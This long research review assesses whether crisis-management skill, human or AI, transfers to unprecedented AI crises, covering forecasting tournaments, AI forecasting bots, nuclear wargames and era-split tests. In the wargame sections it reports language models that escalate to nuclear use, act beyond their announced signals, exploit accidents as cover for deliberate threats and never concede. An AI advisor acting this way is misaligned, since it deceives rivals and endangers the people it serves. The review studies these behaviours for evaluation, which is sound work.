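Horowitz and Stam (2014) studied the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 and found that the leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. Gelpi and Grieco (2001) found that from 1918 to 1992, leaders who were new in office were more likely to face military challenges from other states, perhaps because rivals expected them to give way.

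These studies measure how often crises begin, not whether experienced leaders handle them better. That skill is hard to measure because leaders do not face crises at random. If rivals challenge an experienced leader only when they are very determined, her crises will be harder and her results may look worse.

In *No Substitute for Experience*, Saunders (2017) compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. George H. W. Bush had much more foreign policy experience than his son, and some of the same advisers served both. Saunders argues that the father's experience allowed him to question his advisers and notice gaps in their plans, while the son delegated more and his advisers' biases went unchecked. The comparison covers only two wars, so other explanations are possible. If she is right, an AI adviser's value would also depend on whether the leader knows enough to question it.

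Better evidence exists about how governments make decisions. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) rated how American presidents and their advisers had handled nineteen crises since the Second World War, counting faults such as ignoring alternatives or information that did not fit. Crises handled with more faults turned out worse for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict. The political scientist David Welch disputed their reading of the Cuban missile crisis. They also based their ratings on histories written by people who knew the outcomes, so hindsight may have influenced the ratings.

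### What political forecasters could and could not do

In the best-known test of political experts, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over many years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, these experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. They also did about as well outside their own speciality as within it. The better forecasters drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, while the worse ones explained everything with one grand theory.

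Forecasters showed more skill in later tournaments with shorter questions. Tetlock and his colleagues identified superforecasters, people who stayed near the top year after year. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others found that they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. An hour of training also helps. fp21 cites a study in which untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing and trained ones 41% more accurate. The training mostly taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before.

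Knowing the region did not improve forecasts about it, and neither did access to secret information. This suggests that the skill lies in handling evidence rather than knowing a subject, which is encouraging for transfer. But the forecasting questions all came from one period and were mostly about politics. It would be much stronger evidence if superforecasters also did well on questions about a new technology.

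### Forecasting AI with a record in politics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict events related to risks such as war, pandemics and AI. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, including four about AI milestones that systems had reached. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

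| AI result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists came closer on all four results, giving them two to four times as much probability as the other group did. Neither group did well, since even the specialists thought three of the results were unlikely and the fourth slightly less likely than not. Rapid progress in language models was behind all four, so they are not four separate surprises.

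Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because specialists in other fields did not share the AI specialists' advantage. Specialists in climate technology expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also overestimated carbon capture by more than superforecasters did. Perhaps specialists expect their own field to move quickly, which was right for AI but wrong for climate technology. If so, the AI specialists' lead is weaker evidence of their knowledge than it seems.

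Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, offers a more ordinary explanation for part of the gap. The specialists may have done better because they had heard about Minerva, a new model that had raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50% in July 2022, around the time the superforecasters made their first forecasts. Those forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%, but it had reached 69.6% by June 2023. A short briefing, which a prime minister can get in four days, might have closed some of the gap.

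The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-term risks, including risks from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, so leaders could not use short-term accuracy to decide whose warnings to believe. This does not show that the accurate forecasters are wrong about those risks.

Newer surveys show that both groups still underestimate AI progress, and that superforecasters are catching up with the specialists. In late 2025, the median specialist expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though a reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems.

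Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a change when the institute surveyed the panel again in April and May 2026. Superforecasters expected AI systems to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours by 2028, while specialists expected this by 2030. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040 about twice as much as specialists had. Both groups' forecasts were still too slow. They expected AI to reach the same success rate on tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but one model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

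Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, specialists underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Specialists still made some large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have not finished checking the solution.

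Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, reports that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025 he had corrected this mistake, and his forecasts improved. The company leaders may not have been more skilled than he was, since people who always predict fast progress will look good whenever progress is fast.

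Superforecasters therefore did not keep their lead when they moved from politics to AI, but they remained willing to change their minds. Changing their minds took most of a year, with new results arriving every few weeks, and the prime minister has four days. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, nobody has yet shown that they can do so on questions about what would happen if a government took a given step, which are the questions she has to ask.

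### Ranking the seven skills

The table ranks the skills by how well the evidence supports their transfer to an AI crisis.

| Rank | Skill | Support for transfer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running a sound decision process | Good | Moderate. Training and teamwork improve forecasts on many subjects, but the study of nineteen crises is disputed |
| 2 | Reasoning about bargains and commitments | Fairly good | Moderate to weak. Theory and classroom experiments support it, without tests in real crises |
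| 3 | Estimating probabilities | Mixed | Strong on political questions, and moderate on AI, where superforecasters at first did worse than specialists |
| 4 | Modelling a rival's aims and beliefs | Mixed | Moderate. Unaided experts barely beat guessing, and careful use of analogies helps |
| 5 | Noticing that a case is new | Doubtful | Weak. Case studies and one well-known puzzle |
| 6 | Weighing values | Unknown | Almost none, because no outcome shows which trade-off was right |
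| 7 | Knowing how the thing at stake works | Poor | Moderate. Expertise in one field rarely helps in another |

The order of the first three skills is debatable. Probability estimation has by far the most data behind it, but it ranks third partly because it is the only one of the three that anyone has tested on AI, and the results were poor. Bargaining might do just as badly in a similar test.

The ability to notice that a case is new ranks low for a different reason. Kahneman and Klein regard it as a mark of real expertise, citing doctors who realise that a patient fits no familiar diagnosis. But those doctors know the familiar diagnoses very well, so the skill may depend on having seen many ordinary cases, and nobody has seen many ordinary AI crises.

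Values rank sixth because a backtest can show only that an advisor applies its priorities consistently. An advisor that accepted a one-in-three risk of war to remove the missiles from Cuba and one that refused might both be reasoning well. The prime minister can at least ask the advisor which losses it considers worst and compare its answer with her own.

The lowest-ranked skill can still decide the outcome. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival will strike if she keeps the data centre running, that a strike would do 10 units of harm, and that pausing the training for six months would prevent it. Refusing to pause then carries 4 units of expected harm, so she should pause if the delay would do 2 units of harm and refuse if it would do 6. Forecasting and bargaining skill can supply every estimate except the harm from the delay, which depends on how far ahead the model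 would put her country and how quickly others could catch up. The engineers who know most about that probably work for the company that wants to keep training.

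## How language models perform in unfamiliar crises

The skills that carry over best to a new kind of crisis may be different for an AI advisor than for a person, because a language model is trained on text from every field but has never faced the consequences of a decision. Researchers have by far the most data on how well models estimate probabilities. Most of the evidence on how well they bargain and judge rivals comes from a few simulated crises.

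### Forecasts on live questions

Questions that are still open test forecasting models better than backtests do, because nobody knows the answers yet. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, casts doubt on earlier claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters, because those claims relied mostly on questions that had already closed. It cites a study in which models answering as if they did not know an outcome scored very differently from models that did not know it.

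Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a fairer comparison. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots are programs that gather news and pass it to language models. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so lucky guesses on these 99 could not have affected the selection.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. The bots averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. If the professionals gave 70% to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and −1.25 means about 69%. The spring 2026 gap is small enough to be luck, although nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

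On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the contest covers only four months, so it cannot test forecasts over several years.

A second source of live results is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It has since estimated how they would have done on newer questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable with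 time. The institute plans to collect new predictions from superforecasters this autumn.

The results differ by type of question. Some ForecastBench questions come from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. In early results, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. Other questions come from prediction markets and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

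That second result may depend a lot on market prices. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters receive the market's current price with each of these questions. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it. A system could therefore match the superforecasters mainly by staying close to the price. If the prime minister's rival delivered its ultimatum in secret, her advisor would have no market price to start from.

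There is less evidence on how bots and people compare by subject. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed in July, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better in everything else. A bot from the company Preseen beat every human entrant in a finance contest on Metaculus, which supports the first half of his guess. September's Metaculus Cup, which mixed many subjects, is weak evidence against the second half.

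### Forecasts when the past is a poor guide

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, attributes the bots' success mainly to research. A model can do a skilled forecaster's week of work in half an hour and can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar events have happened. This advantage shrinks when few similar events have happened.

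In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to favour the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time." This is sound advice for ordinary questions, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest ended in "No". But in a crisis over a technology that changes every month, the same instruction could lead an advisor to expect a rival to keep behaving as it always has.

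Models also become less accurate as the world changes after their training. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites the Daily Oracle benchmark, on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Letting the models search for news reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. An advisor that was right in 80% of cases and lost the same share of its accuracy would be right in about 63%. The Daily Oracle measured accuracy during ordinary change, not an unprecedented crisis, so the loss in an AI crisis could be larger.

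This matters most to the prime minister when the subject is AI itself. AI forecasters, like human ones, have kept underestimating AI's progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. This summer the best of the AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2026. OpenAI's September claim, still unconfirmed, concerns one of these problems.

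Some researchers attribute the poor forecasts on AI questions to a single run of bad luck, since all AI results depend on the same underlying progress. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little, works less well for AI than reasoning from a theory of what drives progress. Telling a forecasting system to assume that AI would advance quickly did not solve the problem, because the system raised its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply for each one. An AI advisor may therefore misjudge how far ahead an unfinished model would put one country, even if it has read more about AI than any diplomat.

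Alexander's reaction shows how hard it is to use such forecasts. He asked two commercial systems for the chance that the United States and China would agree on a treaty to slow AI and verify it by checking data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the systems were not good at this kind of question, and he admitted that this looked bad. He may be right, since he has little data on how they do on strange, society-wide events. But a leader could dismiss any unwelcome forecast about an AI crisis on the same grounds. The two systems' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because language models tend to share errors.

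Models are also weaker at predicting what would follow from each choice, which the prime minister needs to know. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought models were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

### Three models in command of nuclear weapons

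In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested several of the other skills at once by having language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. One country had better technology, and the other had a stronger conventional army and a leader who liked taking risks.

Each turn, a player assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both players moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other's choice in that turn. They picked actions from a list of 30 that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne placed the actions on a scale that rises to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. Occasionally the game replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action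 was replaced knew that this was an accident.

The three models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline. The win counts in the table exclude the games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | Average error in predicting the rival's move |
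|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 149 points |

Payne reports that players used smaller, "tactical" nuclear weapons at least once in 20 of the 21 games (95%). This figure may be too high, because it counts every action at 450 or above on his scale, including the threat of strategic nuclear attack at 850. One Claude player chose that threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

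Even allowing for this, the models were far more willing to use nuclear weapons than governments have been since 1945. But Payne did not have people play the same game, so the comparison is with real governments in different circumstances. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) warns against applying the result to the real world, because the countries in the game often faced a first strike or annihilation. It also notes that Payne did not use the companies' strongest models, and newer ones have since replaced all three.

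Earlier studies had similar results. According to Payne, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and American national security experts the same US–China crisis scenario, and the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Both studies used models that are now long out of date, so they are mainly of historical interest.

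### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Without a deadline, it signalled and showed restraint, and lost. When it faced certain defeat by a fixed turn, it escalated sharply and usually won. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, which rewards answers that human raters consider harmless, gave the model a high threshold for escalation that a deadline could overcome, though he notes that nobody outside the company can confirm this.

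Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the story. The small number of games also weakens the result. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's chance of winning, a split as lopsided as 0 wins in 4 games and 6 wins in 8 would still turn up about 6% of the time. The jump in its use of nuclear weapons is harder to attribute to luck.

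The finding is directly relevant to the prime minister because she has four days. An advisor that recommended restraint in thirty backtests may have done so partly because the questions had no time limit. Her staff could rerun the backtests with a deadline and see whether the advice changes.

### Reading a rival

Payne claims that the models showed a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else believes and intends. Their descriptions of one another partly support him. Claude was broadly right when it wrote that GPT-5.2 kept bluffing about nuclear weapons and backing down, and GPT-5.2 was broadly right when it wrote that Claude would skip steps on the escalation ladder when that suited it.

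The forecasts failed when the rival changed its behaviour. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch a purely conventional attack on the last turn, citing its habit of not doing what it had announced. GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes.

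This is a concept shift within a single game, because restraint meant something different early in the game than near the end. The shift was predictable. Game theorists have written for decades that a reputation is of little use on the last turn, since there are no later turns in which to benefit from it. The models were probably trained on this work but did not apply it, much as the students with the tumour puzzle failed to use a story they had just read.

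One of Payne's examples of failure is less clear than he suggests. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might hide a real strike, but still predicted a nuclear threat, and all-out war followed. However, GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final warning, which the accident rule turned into war, so Gemini's forecast was close to GPT-5.2's actual choice.

### Signals, accidents and concessions

The models often acted differently from what they had announced. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low. At higher stakes it usually did more than it had announced, in 70% of middle-level actions and 60% of high-level ones. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record of past turns but did not adjust. Payne calls Claude's behavior a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

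Payne bases his claim about intent on what the models wrote before they acted, but that reasoning may not be the real cause of their actions. GPT-5.2's most dramatic surprise also involved less deception than it first appears. On its last turn, it publicly signalled the same nuclear campaign that it privately chose. The rival didn't believe the signal because of earlier bluffs, and Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned that.

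Accidents matter in an AI crisis because a government may have to persuade a rival that nobody ordered an attack. About 86% of Payne's games contained at least one accident, and some players treated their own accident as an opportunity. One Claude player wrote that its rival didn't know its escalation was accidental and might think it was planned. The player used the accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear signal. An advisor that did this after a real accident would ruin the prime minister's best chance of calming things down.

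The models also never conceded in the tournament, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all actions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the rival stepped back only 25% of the time. The Cuban missile crisis was settled partly by an American promise to remove missiles from Turkey, which a player that never concedes could not have made.

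The models in Payne's games also wrote down sensible doubts and then ignored them. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat in the same turn. A government that makes its AI advisor list risks before recommending an action will get a better record of the reasoning, but on this evidence the recommendation may not take those risks into account.

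### The same crisis with and without an aim

A September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online strategy magazine, describes a similar game with a very different result. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a military crisis over an old border dispute. AI players ran both countries and could write any move they liked.

The experimenters first let the players set their own aims. The two sides avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. The experimenters then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the experimenters told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

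The essay suggests that escalation depends on the goals a game sets rather than on the model's disposition. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had earlier attributed it to training texts, which contain far more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. The essay acknowledges that three cases with a few runs each cannot settle the question. In Payne's game, unlike the essay's, players had explicit goals and chose from a menu, and nobody knows which of these differences mattered.

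Payne's own prompts lend some support to the essay. In one scenario, a player was told that its opportunity might not come again, and a Claude player cited this as its reason for threatening a strategic attack. But his results show that the choice of model matters too. In the same scenario, about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Aims and dispositions both seem to matter, but neither experiment is large enough to show how much.

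If a model avoided nuclear use in three runs out of three, its true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To separate the effects of the two design differences, researchers would need four versions of the game, with and without an aim and with and without a menu. Telling a 50% rate from a 30% rate would take about 90 runs of each version. AI players make this feasible, since by the essay's estimate they can complete hundreds of games in hours. But more runs of one model only measure that model more precisely and don't correct any bias it has. Researchers would also have to compare different models and check them against something outside the models, such as people playing the same game.

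The results of the staff's thirty backtests also depend on how the questions are worded. In the Cuba case, "What should Kennedy do?" may produce different advice from "How can Kennedy get the missiles out?" Suppose the advisor is right 80% of the time when the question is neutral and 50% when it states an aim. It would score about 24 out of 30 on neutral questions. But a prime minister has an aim and will probably state it, in which case her chance of good advice would be 50%. The staff should test the advisor with the kind of question she will ask, including the aims and the deadline.

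### Advice that depends on the country

*AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, measured what language models tend to recommend. Scholars of international relations wrote 400 scenarios, with more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for them, and used these to test widely used models of the kind behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama.

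Some models leaned much more towards escalation than others. All were more likely to advise the United States, Britain and France to escalate than to advise Russia or China to do so. All also leaned strongly towards cooperation, especially when advising the United States and Britain.

CSIS attributes the differences between countries to the training data. It suggests that models favour cooperation because historical texts discuss Western-led institutions so often, and warns that this preference, though suited to past norms, may not suit present rivalries. It also says that models struggle to anticipate changes such as new leaders or major events. Success on past crises may therefore not transfer to new ones, since the models' advice reflects the period that the texts describe.

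The benchmark measures preferences but cannot show which are right. Advising Britain and Russia differently might be sensible if their situations differ, but the result shows that a country's name can affect the advice. If rivals consulted similar models, this bias could prevent both from standing firm at once, though neither side would accept that outcome if it knew about the bias. The study is from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

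### Learning rules that nobody explains

An AI crisis may have rules that no past crisis had, so the ability to learn new rules is worth testing separately. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this ability with small games that come without instructions. Players must find out by trial what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. As with the stated aim in the border dispute, the score depended on the set-up as well as the model.

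The rise shows that models can now handle unfamiliar rules far better than they could in the spring, so any claim that they can only repeat what they have read is out of date. But it is weak evidence about statecraft. A game of this kind has fixed rules that a player can discover by experiment, and a clear sign of success at the end. The prime minister cannot refuse the ultimatum to see what happens and then start again. Her rival also watches her, hides some of its intentions, and can change its behaviour once it understands hers.

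Larger strategy games come a little closer. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a game about building civilisations, to study how well models predict the effects of a choice. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which is impossible with real history. Freeciv also has rival players, but its rules are public, and a model may have read a lot about how to win.

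### No common yardstick

To test whether skill in historical crises carries over to AI crises, researchers would have to give the same models one of each and score both the same way. Neither Payne nor the *War on the Rocks* experiment did this. Payne's crises were fictional versions of the Cold War, and the other experiment concerned a border. If a model plays either game badly, we can't tell whether it would do better, worse or about the same in an AI crisis.

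One difficulty is scoring very different emergencies on the same scale. *Crisis-Bench* (Lin, Ran and colleagues, 2026) does this, but only for corporate crises. Twelve models each managed public relations in 80 invented crises at companies ranging from drug makers to carmakers, with every crisis simulated over seven days. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged each public statement as an outsider would, and a formula turned its judgements into a share price that started at $100.

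The best model, GPT-5.1, finished with an average price of about $68, and the worst with about $33. GPT-5-mini was both the judge and one of the twelve contestants, and it received the highest score for public trust, so it may have given higher scores to answers like its own. The judge also had only the information available to the public, so a company could gain by concealing damaging facts. For example, a developer that didn't disclose that its agents had broken into a government's computers might have scored well until the break-in became public.

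## Tests that measure transfer directly

Nobody has yet scored the same advisor on both historical and AI crises, but the prime minister's staff could approximate that test in several ways. They could tune an advisor on one era and test it on the next, or study models trained only on old texts. They could also write AI crisis scenarios and have experts judge the advisor's responses, or record the advisor's forecasts and recommendations before anyone knows how events turn out.

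### Tuning on one era and testing on the next

Era splits have shown how much accuracy simple models of conflict lose outside their own period. To find out what the arrival of nuclear weapons would have cost an advisor, testers could take these steps:

1. Fix the date of the break and the list of crises before seeing any scores.
2. Tune the advisor on crises from before 1945, but hold some of them back.
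3. Score it on the crises held back and on half of the crises from 1945 to 1962.
4. Tune a second copy on the other half of the 1945–1962 crises, and score it on the same later crises as the first copy.

The second copy shows how much of the first copy's drop in accuracy is due to the later crises being harder. Suppose the first copy is right in 80% of the earlier crises and 62% of the later ones, while the second copy is right in 74% of the later ones. Then harder cases account for 6 points of the 18-point drop, and the break accounts for the other 12.

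Testers could do the same in finance by tuning on crises before 2007 and testing on 2008. But 2008 was one crisis. Officials in many countries made dozens of decisions, most of which depended on how the same panic would spread, so thirty of those decisions provide much less evidence than thirty separate crises.

If an advisor passed, what it learned from older crises still worked after a change that overturned some of the old rules. The computing would be cheap and historians' time would cost more, but the shortage of cases is a bigger obstacle. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 crises from before the change and 290 from after it, more than the crisis records that Douglass and colleagues used could supply. Detecting a fall from 80% to 55% takes about 50 from each period.

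The test is also flawed because a modern language model has already read about the Cold War, and tuning it only on earlier crises doesn't remove that knowledge. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work either, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found in tests of nine models on 477 forecasting questions. A model told that its knowledge stopped in January 2023 could still draw on Joe Biden's later withdrawal from the presidential race. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare this to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed. Splitting crises by era will therefore probably understate how much a modern model's performance drops across the 1945 break.

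24.kg's *Новая компания Epochal научит искусственный интеллект предсказывать будущее* describes a new product that solves part of the problem, an archive of more than a trillion web pages that shows an AI agent only what was online before a chosen minute. The archive covers thirty years, so it could help with a test on 2008 but not one on 1945. It controls what a model looks up but not what the model learned in training, so its developers match the date to each model's training period.

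### What two drops would tell a leader

Suppose the staff run both tests and find that, after adjusting for harder cases, the advisor's accuracy falls by 10 percentage points from crises before 1945 to those after it, and by 25 points from crises before 2008 to those after it. The advisor was right in 80% of past crises, so the same drops would leave it right in 70% or 55% of AI crises. The prime minister was right in 60% of past crises. If she were equally accurate in AI crises, she should rely on the advisor if its accuracy fell by 10 points and on her own judgment if it fell by 25.

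Based on the two numbers, she should expect the advisor to do worse in an AI crisis than its record suggests, and she knows that a drop large enough to erase its 20-point lead has happened before.

The average loss in the two results is 17.5 points, which would leave the advisor at 62.5%, just ahead of her, but two results can't show how widely such losses vary. If the loss from an AI break came from the same distribution as the other two, it would have a one in three chance of being the largest of the three, and so of exceeding 25 points. The data don't show how far above 25 points it could be.

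Testing more breaks would help only slowly. With nine past breaks, the chance that the next is worse than all of them is one in ten, and with nineteen it is one in twenty. Testers would struggle to find nineteen clean breaks in modern history. These odds also hold only if an AI break is comparable to the others, but neither 1945 nor 2008 involved agents that act without orders or an advisor whose maker had a stake in the decision.

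The scores are also noisy. With 30 crises on each side of a break, chance alone could move the measured loss by about 22 points in either direction. The difference between losses of 10 and 25 points might therefore be due to chance, so it isn't enough for the staff to conclude that the advisor handles new weapons better than new kinds of finance.

The same tests can be applied to people, because the officials who handled the Berlin blockade in 1948 had, like the advisor, learned about crises before 1945. If the panel judges that officials chose well in 60% of the earlier crises and 45% of the later ones, their success rate fell 15 points while the advisor's fell 10, so the advisor's lead grew. Assuming a similar drop for the prime minister is better than assuming none, though the tests don't measure hers directly.

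### Models that have read only old texts

A cleaner era split would use a model trained on no text about the later period. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, proposes training a model on texts up to 2019 and testing its forecasts up to 2024. The training data would include nothing about the pandemic, so testers could find out which ways of turning a raw model into a good forecaster work when it hasn't memorized the answers.

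Researchers built several such models in 2025 and 2026, some with much earlier cutoffs. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked five of them about events before their cutoffs. A model had to give the right year and add something correct that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Latest texts | Parameters | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0% |
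| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% |

Two other families of language models have several cutoffs each, so they can be used to test more than one break. Göttlich and colleagues' Ranke-4B has versions whose training data stop in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev. ChronoGPT has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so testers could test the 2006 version on the crash of 2008.

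The main result so far concerns surprise, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. It equals −log₂(*p*)/*n*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the text and *n* is the text's length in bytes, roughly the number of characters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues saw similar rises around the cutoffs of the models they measured, while a modern model's surprise stayed almost flat.

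A model's surprise at an event is a poor guide to its strategic judgement, since it may find the event unlikely only because the words are new. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%. The activities were the same, so the change in style alone moved the scores. An advisor tested on events from before and after 1945 could lose as many points just from unfamiliar vocabulary.

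The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports the model's answer to a question closer to strategy. When asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." It also warned of possible fighting between China and Japan, and Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. This is only one answer, and many careful people in 1930 would have given the same one.

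After seeing a few short computer programs, which didn't exist in 1930, Talkie also wrote some correct ones. For example, it changed a plus sign to a minus in a program that shifted each letter of a message five places forward, so that the program shifted them back. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples, and it did far worse than a model of the same design trained on the modern web.

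Later facts still get into these models. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to their own filter, which sorted journals by the year each series began. Under a looser standard that ignores the date, talkie recalled 53% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of later ones. If it recalls both kinds equally easily, its training text covers roughly one in sixty of the later events. Developers can also introduce modern ideas when they train a model to hold a conversation. Talkie's developers, for example, used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade its answers.

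The bigger problem is that models trained only on historical text are weak. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that they did best when the test measured which answer they assigned the highest probability. They could not compete with commercial models when they had to write an answer, as an advisor would. The supply of old text is also limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT, which is far behind any model a government would use as an advisor now.

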